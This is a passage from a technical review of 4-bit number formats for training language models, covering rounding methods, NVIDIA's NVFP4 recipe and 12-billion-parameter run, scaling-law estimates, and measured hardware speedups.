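Rounding to the nearest value gives the smallest error for each number, but stochastic rounding keeps the errors from being biased in one direction. For example, 2.2 lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3, so stochastic rounding turns it into 3 with a probability of 20% and 2 with a probability of 80%, which makes the average exactly 2.2.

For this to work in MXFP4, Tseng and colleagues first had to stop large values from clipping. The format's basic scaling rule can leave a block's largest value just under 8, but FP4's maximum is 6, so they multiplied every value by 3/4 before rounding. Because this shrank both inputs to each matrix multiplication, they multiplied the result by 16/9 to compensate.

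Stochastic rounding also adds noise, especially in blocks with outliers. To reduce it, the researchers applied a Hadamard transform, which replaces a group of values with scaled sums and differences of those values. For example, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which a shared scale fits much better. The transform is a kind of rotation, so applying it to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves their product unchanged before rounding.

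In a model with 345 million weights, plain MXFP4 gradients raised the validation loss from 2.49 to 2.60, and using the Hadamard transform and stochastic rounding together brought it down to 2.51. With 1.3 billion weights and 42 billion tokens, either technique alone was nearly enough. Over 210 billion tokens, however, the Hadamard transform alone left a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 10.02, against 9.92 in BF16, while adding stochastic rounding gave 9.90. A shorter experiment would not have shown this difference, and the 6.7-billion-weight run was short. Its validation loss matched BF16, but its training loss was 2.08 against 2.04.

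Chmiel and colleagues tested more precisely where stochastic rounding helps. Each of the three multiplications has two inputs, and they applied it to one of the six inputs at a time in a 350-million-weight model. Stochastic rounding lowered the loss when applied to the gradients in either backward multiplication or to the activations in the weight-gradient multiplication. Rounding to the nearest value was better for the other three inputs.

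They also compared block sizes from 8 to 128 values and seven formats for the scale. Blocks smaller than 16 brought little further gain, and E4M3 was one of the two best scale formats. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and E4M3 scales, so the tests gave its design some support from outside NVIDIA.

Their 7-billion-weight model still ended slightly behind one trained in BF16. They attribute this to gradients shrinking as a model improves, until rounding noise starts to drown them out. They put the threshold where the typical gradient is √3, or about 1.7, times the typical noise.

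The threshold is less of a hard limit than the paper suggests. Let r be the ratio of gradient to noise. If the loss curves equally in all directions, the paper's formula implies that a step of the best size makes r²/(1 + r²) as much progress as the best step without noise. Extra noise slows training most sharply at the threshold, r = √3, but a step there still makes three quarters of the noise-free progress.

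The practical advice is better supported. In a test with a 60-million-weight model, switching to more precise gradients partway through training immediately closed the gap to the baseline. For the 7-billion-weight model, a short final phase with NVFP4 in the forward pass and BF16 gradients also closed the gap. A developer could therefore do most of a run in 4 bits and use higher precision only at the end.

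### Quartet's case for 4 bits

Castro and colleagues asked whether the extra speed of 4-bit arithmetic makes up for the lost quality. Their scaling law treats the two passes separately:

L = (A/(N × eff_N)^α + B/(D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

Rounding the forward pass makes the weights less effective, by a factor eff_N, and rounding the gradients makes the data less effective, by a factor eff_D. Both factors are 1 when rounding does no harm.

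The forward and backward passes needed different methods. The best method for the forward pass came from *QuEST* (2025) and combines a Hadamard transform with a scale chosen to minimize the average squared error. It gave an eff_N of 0.65, compared with 0.44 for stochastic rounding. Stochastic rounding was better for the gradients, with an eff_D of 0.85 compared with 0.18 for the QuEST method in runs with 800 tokens per weight. Quartet uses each method where it works best, and its overall eff_N is 0.64 and its eff_D is 0.94. The strongest earlier 4-bit method in the comparison had an eff_N of 0.50 and an eff_D of 0.15.

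If 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit, a developer can double the size of a model without making it slower to run. The larger model has 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 times the effective weights of the 8-bit one and trains on the same number of tokens, each worth 6% less. This is a good trade for models trained on a great deal of text per weight, because their size limits them more than their data does. Castro and colleagues concluded that 4 bits might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

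With Quartet's figures, the calculation in this section's first table shows full 4-bit training delivering 2 × 0.64 × 0.94, or about 1.20 times the effective training of an 8-bit run for the same training cost, compared with 0.46 times using Kumar and colleagues' constants. To break even, 4-bit training has to be at least 1.66 times as fast as 8-bit. Castro and colleagues measured a speedup of up to about 1.8 times for a model's linear layers on an RTX 5090, a consumer card from the Blackwell generation, which leaves a gain of at most about 8%.

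If training cost is all that matters, Quartet's figures also support a different split, with only the gradients in 4 bits. Compared with 8-bit training, this would be 1.5 times as fast but reduce the data's value by 6%, for an overall gain of about 1.41 times. Running only the forward pass in 4 bits would be 1.2 times as fast but reduce the data's value by 36%, for an overall factor of 0.77, which is worse than staying in 8 bits. The main reason to run the forward pass in 4 bits is therefore to make the finished model cheaper to use.

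### Why the two estimates differ

The two papers disagree about how much damage the rounding does, and most of that difference comes from the method. Both assume that halving the bits doubles the speed. Kumar and colleagues used a single scale for each entire activation tensor and no Hadamard transform. At 4 bits, their fitted brackets are 0.70 for the weights, 0.83 for the keys and values, and only 0.33 for the activations. Quartet uses MXFP4, whose small blocks confine the damage from an outlier, and leaves attention itself at higher precision.

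The number format matters too. Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to integer formats. Their appendix also tested floating-point formats, but the 4-bit one was E3M0, which has no mantissa bits and can represent only zero and powers of two. The FP4 format in Blackwell chips can also represent 1.5, 3 and 6. *QuEST* used a similar formula with better rounding in the forward pass, and the best precision moved to about 4 bits, which is further evidence that it depends on the method.

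Some of the disagreement is about what a developer holds fixed. Kumar and colleagues found that if the number of weights is fixed, the best precision rises as the model trains on more tokens. Quartet assumes, in its argument about Llama 3, that the developer uses the extra speed to build a larger model. If memory or product plans prevent that, the model performs as if it had only 64% of its weights, and more data can make up for only part of the loss.

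Both laws are also based on very small models. Kumar and colleagues' models had at most 220 million weights. Castro and colleagues fitted their basic constants to models of 30 to 200 million weights, but derived Quartet's two factors from five runs of a 30-million-weight model on at most 12 billion tokens. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights, more than 250 times as many as that model.

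Their 7-billion-weight run was mainly a test of stability. It reached a perplexity of 17.77, against 16.40 in BF16, which is the 2.9% loss gap in the table above. Converting the BF16 model to MXFP4 after training gave 18.19, so a developer who wanted a 4-bit model anyway would have done better to train in 4 bits.

### The evidence in mid-2025

By the summer of 2025 there was good reason to believe that 4-bit training could work for models with several billion weights, and little reason to treat 7 to 8 bits as a natural limit. Computing the gradients, which accounts for two thirds of the arithmetic, looked easier to move to 4 bits than the forward pass, where 4 bits still noticeably reduced quality.

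It was much less certain whether these results would hold for a frontier model. The longest run used 210 billion tokens, about a seventieth of the 15 trillion in NVIDIA's simulated MXFP8 test, and problems with low precision often appear late in training. The net gain in speed was also unknown, because nobody had published a full training run on real 4-bit hardware. On Quartet's figures, there would have been no benefit if the speedup had fallen modestly short of the ideal factor of two.

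By mid-2025, it was unclear whether frontier labs would stay with 8 bits for some years or better recipes would soon close the gap. NVIDIA studied longer runs in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (September 2025). *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) later found that running all three multiplications in MXFP4 on real 4-bit chips required 8–9% more tokens than FP8. Theory has developed more slowly, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) still describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as mostly empirical.

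## NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run and its recipe, September 2025

In September 2025 NVIDIA reported a 4-bit training run almost 50 times as long as any of the early experiments. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, which the company revised in March 2026, describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. All three multiplications in most linear layers used NVFP4 values. The model's final loss was about 1.5% higher than that of an FP8 version, but the two scored about the same on most benchmarks.

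The model has 62 blocks, of which 28 are feed-forward, 28 are Mamba-2 and only 6 are attention. Mamba-2 layers carry a fixed-size summary of the text from token to token, which takes less compute than comparing every token with all earlier ones. NVIDIA took the design from the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 2, which it had trained in FP8 on 20 trillion tokens, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025).

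Each training step covered about 6 million tokens, so the run took about 1.7 million steps. The learning rate stayed constant for the first 8 trillion tokens and fell to a hundredth of that value over the last 2 trillion. The FP8 baseline used block scaling much like DeepSeek's and kept the model's first block and last two blocks in BF16.

NVIDIA's recipe adds four techniques to the number format. To test them, the researchers took the 12-billion-weight model after 3.43 trillion tokens, changed one technique at a time and continued training. This takes much less compute than restarting, but it doesn't test which techniques matter early in a run. They tested more variants on an ordinary transformer with 1.2 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens.

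### Sensitive layers in 16 bits

Training diverged when every linear layer ran in NVFP4. The 1.2-billion-parameter model became stable when its last four blocks stayed in BF16, but keeping the first four in BF16 instead did not help. Rounding errors in the weight gradients tended to be largest in the last layers, and the researchers concluded that these layers need more range and precision than FP4 offers.

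NVIDIA kept the first two blocks and the last eight of the 12-billion-parameter model in BF16, which amounted to 16% of the linear layers. This was more than the model needed at that stage, because training stayed stable with only the last four blocks in BF16.

A GB200 is four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, so if the layers kept in BF16 account for 16% of the arithmetic, they take up about 43% of the time spent on linear layers. This lowers the maximum speedup over 8-bit training from 2 to about 1.35. The paper suggests MXFP8 as an alternative for these layers, which would raise the maximum to about 1.72.

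Better rounding has not removed the need to keep some layers in higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined NVIDIA's recipe with several newer techniques and trained a model with 8 billion weights entirely in NVFP4. It diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The early FP4 experiments ran for at most 210 billion tokens, so they could have ended before a failure like this appeared.

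### Random Hadamard transforms

The weight gradient, Xᵀ·G, adds up contributions from many tokens. In this multiplication, each NVFP4 block holds values from 16 different tokens, and one token with an extreme value forces a coarse scale on the other 15. The Hadamard transform reduces the damage. For four numbers, it is:

- y₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2
- y₂ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2
- y₃ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2
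- y₄ = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/2

To map the 10 in the vector (10, 1.2, −1.2, 1.2) to FP4's maximum of 6, the scale must be 10/6, or about 1.67. Dividing 1.2 by this scale gives 0.72, which rounds to 0.5. The chip therefore reads the vector back as roughly (10, 0.83, −0.83, 0.83), with the small values reduced in size by almost a third.

The transform turns the same vector into (5.6, 3.2, 5.6, 5.6). The largest value is now 5.6, so the scale is only 0.93, and rounding changes only one number, from 3.2 to 2.8. Reversing the transform gives (9.8, 1.4, −1.4, 1.4). The outlier is slightly less accurate, but the small values are much closer to their original values, and the total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.16.

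In training, the chip doesn't need to reverse the transform. If H is the transform's matrix, then H·Hᵀ is the identity matrix, so (XᵀH)(HᵀG) = XᵀG.

A fixed transform can also create an outlier, as when it turns (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0). The recipe therefore flips the signs of randomly chosen positions first. If it flips the last one, the input becomes (4, 4, 4, −4), which the transform leaves unchanged, so no outlier appears. NVIDIA drew one random set of signs and used it for every layer throughout the run.

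The 12-billion-weight model did worse without the random signs, but drawing new signs for every transform did not improve it further. Groups of 4 values gave a higher loss than groups of 16, while groups of 128 were only slightly better than 16. In the 1.2-billion-weight model, neither the random signs nor the group size made a noticeable difference, so a developer who tested only that model might have left the signs out.

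NVIDIA used the transform only for the weight gradient. In the 1.2-billion-weight model, applying it to the forward pass or the activation gradient made the loss worse, possibly because it added more rounding error than it removed. For a layer with 5,120 inputs and 20,480 outputs, transforming both matrices in groups of 16 adds only about 0.4% to the operations in the weight-gradient multiplication. Moving the data through memory probably adds more overhead, which NVIDIA reduces by merging the transform with neighbouring operations.

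### One scale for each 16-by-16 block of weights

Blackwell chips require each block's 16 values to lie along the direction in which the chip adds up products. For the weights, this direction differs between the forward pass and the activation-gradient calculation, which uses the transposed matrix. The same weight therefore belongs to a different block in each calculation and can round to two different values.

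Suppose a weight is 2.6. In the forward pass, the largest value in its block is 6, so the scale is 1 and the weight rounds to 3. In the backward pass, the largest value in its block is 9, so the scale is 1.5. Dividing 2.6 by 1.5 gives 1.73, which rounds to 1.5, and multiplying by the scale gives a weight of 2.25. The model made its prediction with a weight of 3, but training computes the gradient with a weight of 2.25, so the result is the gradient of a slightly different model.

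NVIDIA addressed this with two-dimensional scaling, in which each 16-by-16 square of weights shares one scale. Transposing the matrix keeps the same weights together in each square, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values. If the 9 is the largest value in the square, the weight becomes 2.25 in both passes. The drawback is that the 9 sets the scale for 255 other weights instead of 15.

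Although the shared square scales are less precise, their consistency gave both models a lower loss than separate scales for each direction. Activations and gradients kept the finer blocks of 16. Inconsistent activations did little harm until the learning rate began to fall, while inconsistent weights did more, perhaps because their errors enter the activation gradients and travel back through all the earlier layers.

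The recipe applies the Hadamard transform only when computing the weight gradient, partly to preserve the consistency that two-dimensional scaling provides. The other two multiplications use the weights, and transforming the weights along a different direction in each pass would make their rounded values differ between passes. Other recipes give up exact consistency. Agrusa and colleagues, for example, used one-dimensional scales and rounded the already rounded weights a second time for the backward pass.

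### Stochastic rounding of gradients

Like Tseng and colleagues, NVIDIA used stochastic rounding to keep errors in the gradients from leaning in one direction. If x lies between neighbouring FP4 values a and b, it rounds up to b with probability

p = (x − a)/(b − a)

and down to a otherwise. The expected error is

p(b − x) + (1 − p)(a − x) = [(x − a)(b − x) − (b − x)(x − a)]/(b − a) = 0

For example, stochastic rounding takes 4.5 up to 6 a quarter of the time, an error of +1.5, and otherwise down to 4, an error of −0.5. The average error is zero, but the average squared error is 0.75, three times the 0.25 from always rounding to 4.

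Stochastic rounding helps when many values are added together. A thousand values of 4.5 sum to 4,500. Rounding each to the nearest FP4 value gives 4,000, which is 500 too low, while stochastic rounding typically gives a sum about 27 away from 4,500.

The proof applies when x is within FP4's range. A value above 6 can only round down to 6, and the largest value in an NVFP4 block can exceed 6 after scaling because the scale is rounded. The resulting error is small, since the rounded scale is always close to its exact value.

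NVIDIA used stochastic rounding only for gradients, and the 12-billion-weight model needed it in both matrix multiplications of the backward pass. In the 1.2-billion-weight model, applying it to weights or activations made training diverge, probably because the extra noise harms the forward pass, which has little bias to remove. Other recipes, such as *Quartet II* (2026), remove rounding bias with less noise.

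### Loss and benchmark scores

The NVFP4 model's validation loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 model's while the learning rate was constant. As the learning rate fell, the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5%. The paper doesn't explain why. Large weight updates may hide some of the damage from coarse rounding until the updates become small enough for fine adjustments.

The benchmark scores were much closer than the loss gap might suggest:

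| Benchmark group | FP8 | NVFP4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 | +0.83 |
| of which MMLU-Pro | 62.62 | 62.58 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 | +0.68 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 | +2.31 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 | −0.54 |
| Coding | 59.52 | 56.67 | −2.85 |

NVIDIA highlights the result on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Coding was the weakest area, with lower scores on both tests. NVIDIA suspects the lower scores are due to noise, because the score on one of the tests, MBPP+, dropped at the last checkpoint.

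In later work, Agrusa and colleagues trained two other models three times each with NVIDIA's recipe, and scores on similar coding tests varied by about 6 to 7% between identical runs. The coding gap in the 12-billion-weight model is 4.8% of the FP8 score, so it could easily be due to chance. The multilingual gain could easily be due to chance too.

Loss is much less noisy. It varied by less than 0.07% in the same repeated runs, so a gap of 1.5% is almost certainly real. The benchmarks mainly rule out a large drop in ability. NVIDIA ran both models in BF16 for these tests, so the scores don't measure how well the NVFP4 model would do if it ran in 4 bits.

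### What a small loss gap costs in tokens

NVIDIA also compared the two 4-bit formats by training a hybrid model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4, keeping the last eight blocks in BF16 each time. The NVFP4 model's loss was about 1.5% higher than the BF16 model's, and the MXFP4 model's was about 2.5% higher. The researchers then trained MXFP4 models on more text and matched the NVFP4 model's loss after 1.36 trillion tokens, 36% more than the NVFP4 model used.

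A difference of one percentage point can cost this much because loss falls very slowly late in training. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted this scaling law to the results of 240 training runs:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 8 billion weights (N) trained on a trillion tokens (D), the loss is about 2.08. More tokens can reduce only the last term, which is 0.085. One percent of the loss is 0.021, so making up a 1% gap with more tokens means cutting that term by about a quarter.

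Closing a given percentage gap in loss takes a larger proportional increase in tokens as training goes on. According to the formula, doubling the tokens for this model lowers the loss by 4.2% at 10 billion tokens, 2.0% at 100 billion, 0.9% at a trillion and 0.4% at 10 trillion. Closing a 1% gap therefore takes relatively few extra tokens early on, but after a trillion tokens it takes more than twice as many tokens in total.

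NVIDIA's model needed fewer extra tokens to improve than the formula predicts, and 36% more were enough. The formula comes from runs on other text, with at most 500 billion tokens, so it is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the exact number of extra tokens needed.

The 36% figure compares two 4-bit formats, but a developer who already trains in 8 or 16 bits needs to know how NVFP4 compares with those. If closing a loss gap of one percentage point takes 36% more tokens, closing NVFP4's 1.5% gap with BF16 would take about 59% more (1.36^1.5 = 1.59), and probably somewhat more than that because returns diminish. If 8-bit training matches BF16, even a perfect twofold speedup over 8 bits would then yield only about 1.26 times the effective compute (2 / 1.59). This is a rough estimate from one pair of runs, but it suggests that a 1.5% loss gap can cancel most of the gain from the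 speedup.

MXFP4's overhead also depends on the test, so NVIDIA's 36% is not a fixed property of the format. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* reports an overhead of only 8–9%. Its test used a Hadamard transform without random signs and stopped when the model reached a set target on a standard benchmark, probably while the loss was still falling quickly.

### Returning to higher precision at the end

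Training on more text can close the gap in loss with the FP8 baseline, but NVIDIA found a method that takes less compute. It switched the 12-billion-parameter model from NVFP4 to BF16 at 8.2 trillion tokens, shortly after the learning rate began to fall. The model then matched the baseline's loss, with 82% of its training done in 4 bits.

Most of the improvement came from switching the forward pass, which alone reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. Switching only the gradient multiplications did not help. This fits Castro and colleagues' finding that 4-bit rounding is more harmful in the forward pass, but conflicts with the results of Chmiel and colleagues, who closed their gap by switching only the gradients. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason, though one difference is that NVIDIA's run was about 50 times as long.

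The forward pass accounts for a third of the arithmetic, so using BF16 for it in the last 18% of training affects only 6% of all operations. But on a GB200 these operations take four times as long in BF16 as in NVFP4, which lengthens the total time spent on linear layers by about 18%. Switching all three multiplications to BF16 would lengthen it by 54%. NVIDIA suggests that MXFP8, which would be faster than BF16, might work too, but did not report a test of it.

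Switching to BF16 much later, for less than the last 1% of training, still notably reduced the loss with almost no overhead. It did not fully close the gap with the baseline, probably because the learning rate was by then too low for the weights to adjust. The paper recommends switching just before the learning rate starts to fall if matching the baseline's loss is important.

Recovering the loss may not recover everything the model failed to learn. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on invented biographies with simulated NVFP4 and switched to BF16 for the last 20% of training. Recall of rare facts that appeared only before the switch was no better than in models that stayed in NVFP4. Their main models had only about 40 million weights, so the effect might be smaller in a model of useful size.

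### What the run left open

Although the run was long, it took only about 7 × 10^23 operations, counting six per weight and token. That is roughly a fourteenth of what Inflection AI had used for Inflection-2 two years earlier. NVIDIA estimates that training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops, or 10^25 operations and up. Several of the recipe's details mattered at 12 billion weights but not at 1.2 billion, so a model with hundreds of billions of weights might need further changes.

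The model also had few attention blocks and no expert layers, unlike most frontier models. In an expert layer, each expert has less data to average over. NVIDIA left mixture-of-experts models (those with expert layers) for future work, along with reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It later used NVFP4 to train two mixture-of-experts models, Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in these results because NVFP4 gives developers a reason to buy its chips. Competitors can build the open MXFP4 format into their own chips, and Huawei plans to do so starting with its Ascend 950 series, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details efficiency of the NVFP4 format for LLM training*. NVIDIA designed the recipe around NVFP4, and the only change it reports making for MXFP4 was a larger Hadamard transform. A recipe designed for MXFP4 might have narrowed the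 difference.

NVIDIA also claimed more in its marketing than in its paper. *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit*, the company's August 2025 announcement of the result, stated that NVFP4 matched FP8 in every area tested and did not mention the lower coding score, though it did describe NVFP4 training as "still in the research phase". The paper is much more trustworthy because it reports the loss gap, the coding scores and the variants that failed.

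Neither publication shows that 4-bit training saved any time. The announcement advertises matrix multiplications seven times as fast as on the older Hopper chips, but that figure comes from a test of individual multiplications. The 12-billion-weight run did not use the chips' 4-bit multipliers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) later explained that the software rounded the numbers to NVFP4, converted them back and multiplied them in BF16.

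## Measured speed: why much faster arithmetic shortens training by less

A B200 multiplies matrices four times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, and twice as fast as in 8 bits. Developers have been timing training runs on real 4-bit hardware since late 2025, and the speedups are much smaller. With standard software, most runs are 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as in BF16 and 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as in FP8. The largest published speedup over FP8 is 1.73 times, for a very large model on a newer chip.

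### NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter tests

NVIDIA compared four number formats on B200s, using models with 8 billion weights and sequences of 8,192 tokens. Speeds are in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) and count only the operations the model requires, so the ratio of two speeds shows how much faster training runs in one format than in the other.

| Format | Micro-batch | TFLOP/s per GPU | Relative to BF16 | Share of the format's peak |
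|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1,165 | 1 | 52% |
| FP8, one scale per tensor | 2 | 1,547 | 1.33 | 34% |
| MXFP8 | 2 | 1,540 | 1.32 | 34% |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 1,850 | 1.59 | 21% |

NVFP4 was 1.59 times as fast as BF16, but a developer who already trains in 8 bits would gain less, because NVFP4 was only about 1.2 times as fast as FP8.

The NVFP4 run also had a larger micro-batch, the number of sequences a GPU processes at once. According to NVIDIA, 4-bit training uses less memory, which left room for four sequences instead of two. Larger micro-batches make the matrices bigger and spread fixed overhead over more tokens, so part of the gain probably comes from the larger micro-batch rather than faster arithmetic. NVIDIA gives no NVFP4 speed for a micro-batch of two, so the size of that part is unknown.

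### The limit on the speedup

Suppose a share p of a run's time goes to operations that become k times as fast, and nothing else changes. If the run used to take one hour, it now takes 1 − p hours for the unchanged part and p/k hours for the rest, so

speedup = 1/(1 − p + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. On a B200, k is 2 for FP8 and 4 for NVFP4, both relative to BF16. The measured speedups of 1.33 for FP8 and 1.59 for NVFP4 both imply that p is 0.49. Only about half of the BF16 run's time went to operations that sped up in line with the chip's peak speed. Even if those operations took no time, training would be only about twice as fast as in BF16.

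The two estimates match closely partly by luck. The NVFP4 run kept its last four blocks in BF16, while the FP8 run kept only its first and last. That difference should lower p for NVFP4, but the larger micro-batch probably raised it. In both runs, p is smaller than the share of time spent on matrix multiplication, because conversion work and multiplications that fall short of peak speed both reduce it.

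On a B300, NVFP4 arithmetic is six times as fast as BF16, while FP8 is still twice as fast. With the same p, the formula gives a training speedup of about 1.7 over BF16 and 1.3 over FP8. The B300's 4-bit arithmetic is 50% faster than the B200's, but this would shorten the NVFP4 run by only about 7%. These estimates assume the same model, software and batch sizes as on the B200, and the same time for everything except the multiplications. The last assumption is doubtful, because the B300 also computes some other operations faster and has more memory.

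### A test with equal batch sizes

NVIDIA's tests with the MaxText library compare FP8 and NVFP4 more cleanly, because each pair of runs used the same chips and batch size. The speeds are again in TFLOP/s per GPU.

| Model | Chip | FP8 | NVFP4 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GB200 | 1,497 | 2,017 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | GB300 | 1,759 | 2,301 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB200 | 1,557 | 2,241 | 1.44 |
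| Llama 3.1 405B | GB300 | 2,103 | 3,633 | 1.73 |

These runs used NVFP4 only in the feed-forward layers, which do about 81% of the linear-layer arithmetic in the 8B model's blocks. NVIDIA's example script also leaves out the Hadamard transform, so the measured speeds probably don't include the time it takes.

The 8B model's measured gain of 1.31 on the GB300 is close to the predicted 1.3, but it doesn't confirm the formula, which also implies a larger gain on the GB300 than on the GB200. Starting from the 1.35 measured on the GB200, the formula predicts 1.52 for the GB300. It is much more accurate for the 405B model, where it predicts 1.69 and NVIDIA measured 1.73, probably because multiplications take up more of the time in a large model. In the small model, something else seems to have become the bottleneck.

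FP8 training was also faster on the GB300, by 17% for the 8B model and 35% for the 405B model, although both chips have the same peak 8-bit speed. The GB300 is therefore a better training chip even for developers who never use 4-bit arithmetic.

### The MLPerf results

The best-known speed result for 4-bit training comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality target. NVIDIA reached the target for Llama 3.1 405B in 64.6 minutes with 512 GB300 GPUs running in NVFP4. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200 GPUs running in FP8 in the previous round.

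The comparison changes the chip and the format at the same time. According to NVIDIA's technical account of the November 2025 round, besides faster 4-bit arithmetic, the newer chip has 1.5 times the memory and twice the speed on softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into probabilities. NVIDIA had also improved its software since the previous round.

The same account includes a fairer comparison, which used about 2,500 GPUs of the older Blackwell type in both rounds. NVFP4 and better software together raised performance per GPU by 42%. If the gain was the same with 512 GPUs, the new chip and its faster network account for the remaining factor of 1.34.

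Even this split is somewhat arbitrary. The new chip's main advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, so the gain credited to the format or the chip depends on which change is counted first. In the MaxText tests, the 405B model trained 2.33 times as fast with NVFP4 on a GB300 as with FP8 on a GB200. The format accounts for a factor of 1.44 if it is changed first and 1.73 if the chip is changed first, which leaves 1.62 or 1.35 for the chip.

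Unlike a plain speed test, a benchmark with a fixed quality target includes the extra training time needed when a format slows learning. But NVIDIA ran the last few training steps in FP8 to recover accuracy, and the whole run lasted only 64.6 minutes. Even at peak 4-bit speed, 512 GB300s could do only about 3 × 10^22 operations in that time, less than a twentieth of what NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight run took. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about longer runs, where making up a gap in loss takes more tokens.

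Other headline figures also combine the effects of a new chip and a new number format. NVIDIA advertises that a GB200 running in NVFP4 trains the 405B model up to 3.2 times as fast as a Hopper chip in FP8, but a GB200's peak speed is 2.5 times an H100's when both use 8 bits. In the June 2026 round, GB300s were up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200s. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits this to NVFP4, memory and power, while NVIDIA's more technical account names only memory and power as the main causes.

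AMD's gains are smaller. Its MI355X chip is about twice as fast in 4 bits as in 8, and AMD moved its MLPerf language-model entries from FP8 to MXFP4 in the same June 2026 round. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026) report in *Technical Dive into AMD’s MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* that the score for training Llama 3.1 8B improved by 13%. The score for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B (adapting a finished model) improved by 19%, but that run had to finish in FP8 to reach its target. Both gains include the effects of other software improvements.

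These figures measure the time to reach a quality target, so they already include the time spent on any extra tokens. If the 8B entry needed the 8–9% more tokens that *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* reports, it processed tokens about 1.2 times as fast as before, which is close to NVIDIA's B200 result.

### Where the rest of the time goes

*Quartet II* lists timings for the operations in a 4-bit training run of a model with 1.1 billion weights on a single RTX 5090. The run was 1.85 times as fast as in BF16. Based on those timings, the 4-bit multiplications took only 22% of the total time. Attention took 20%, the output layer 15%, normalization 14%, and conversion and scaling 13%. Smaller operations took up the rest.

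This model is too small to be typical. In runs on eight B200s by researchers outside NVIDIA, the speedup over BF16 rose from 1.48 with 3.3 billion weights to 1.68 with 11 billion. At 7.1 billion it was 1.59, confirming the figure from NVIDIA's test.

Converting values to 4 bits takes significant time because the software must compute the scales, then round and pack the values, before the chip can multiply a matrix. It often has to do this twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. In *Quartet II*'s tests on a B200, this work cancelled the speed gain in linear layers for models smaller than about 3 billion weights. In layers the size of a 22-billion-weight model's, the speedup reached 2.5 times, against a theoretical 4 times.

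Measures that protect a run's accuracy also slow it down, by an amount that depends on the software. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight model ran 21% faster on a GB200 without the Hadamard transform and with its last 16 BF16 layers moved to NVFP4. The 21% is the combined effect of both changes. It covers only the forward and backward passes, so the gain in a full run would be smaller.

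That test leaves out communication, as do some direct comparisons with FP8. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) reports speedups of 1.39x to 1.82x over FP8 on workstation and consumer cards, but its measurements exclude communication, data loading and the optimizer. In a large run, GPUs must exchange weights and gradients, and NVFP4 training keeps the gradients in BF16, so faster multiplication does little to shorten that exchange. Thinking Machines Lab's gains of 8% and 20% from its own 4-bit training are also far below the ratio of peak speeds.

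### Fusing conversion with other work

A GPU runs a program as a series of kernels, small routines that each read data from memory and write results back. If one kernel computes a layer's inputs and another converts them to 4 bits, the first has to write the 16-bit values to memory and the second has to read them back. Fusion avoids this by combining the two kernels, so that the GPU converts the values while they are still on the chip.

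In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) tested how much this helps by training an 8-billion-weight model on 160 billion tokens with several versions of the software. The speeds are from separate tests on GB200s.

| Version | Tokens per second per GPU | Relative to BF16 | Final training loss compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,812 | 1 | – |
| NVIDIA's NVFP4 software | 27,622 | 1.47 | +1.3% |
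| Fused NVFP4 | 32,491 | 1.73 | +2.7% |
| Fused MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 37,247 | 1.98 | +2.1% |
| Fused MXFP4 without it | 37,877 | 2.01 | +6.5% |

MXFP4 was faster because it has no tensor-wide scale. NVFP4 does, and to set it, every part of the GPU has to wait until the slowest part has finished searching for the tensor's largest value. *Quartet II* reduces this delay by rounding with provisional scales, then correcting only the scales when the maximum is known. This moves about 20% less data.

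Fusion probably adds less speed than the table suggests, because the fused versions used micro-batches of four and the other two versions used micro-batches of two. The fastest version also had a large loss gap. Adding the Hadamard transform, fused with the conversion, removed most of that gap and reduced the speed by less than 2%. The ranking by quality is less certain, since Hu trained each version only once. On a separate set of text, the MXFP4 model with the transform did slightly better than the BF16 one.

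### Attention in 8 and 4 bits

Attention accounts for about 22% of the arithmetic in an 8-billion-weight Llama model at 8,192 tokens and about half at 32,768 tokens, by the operation count that Hu uses.

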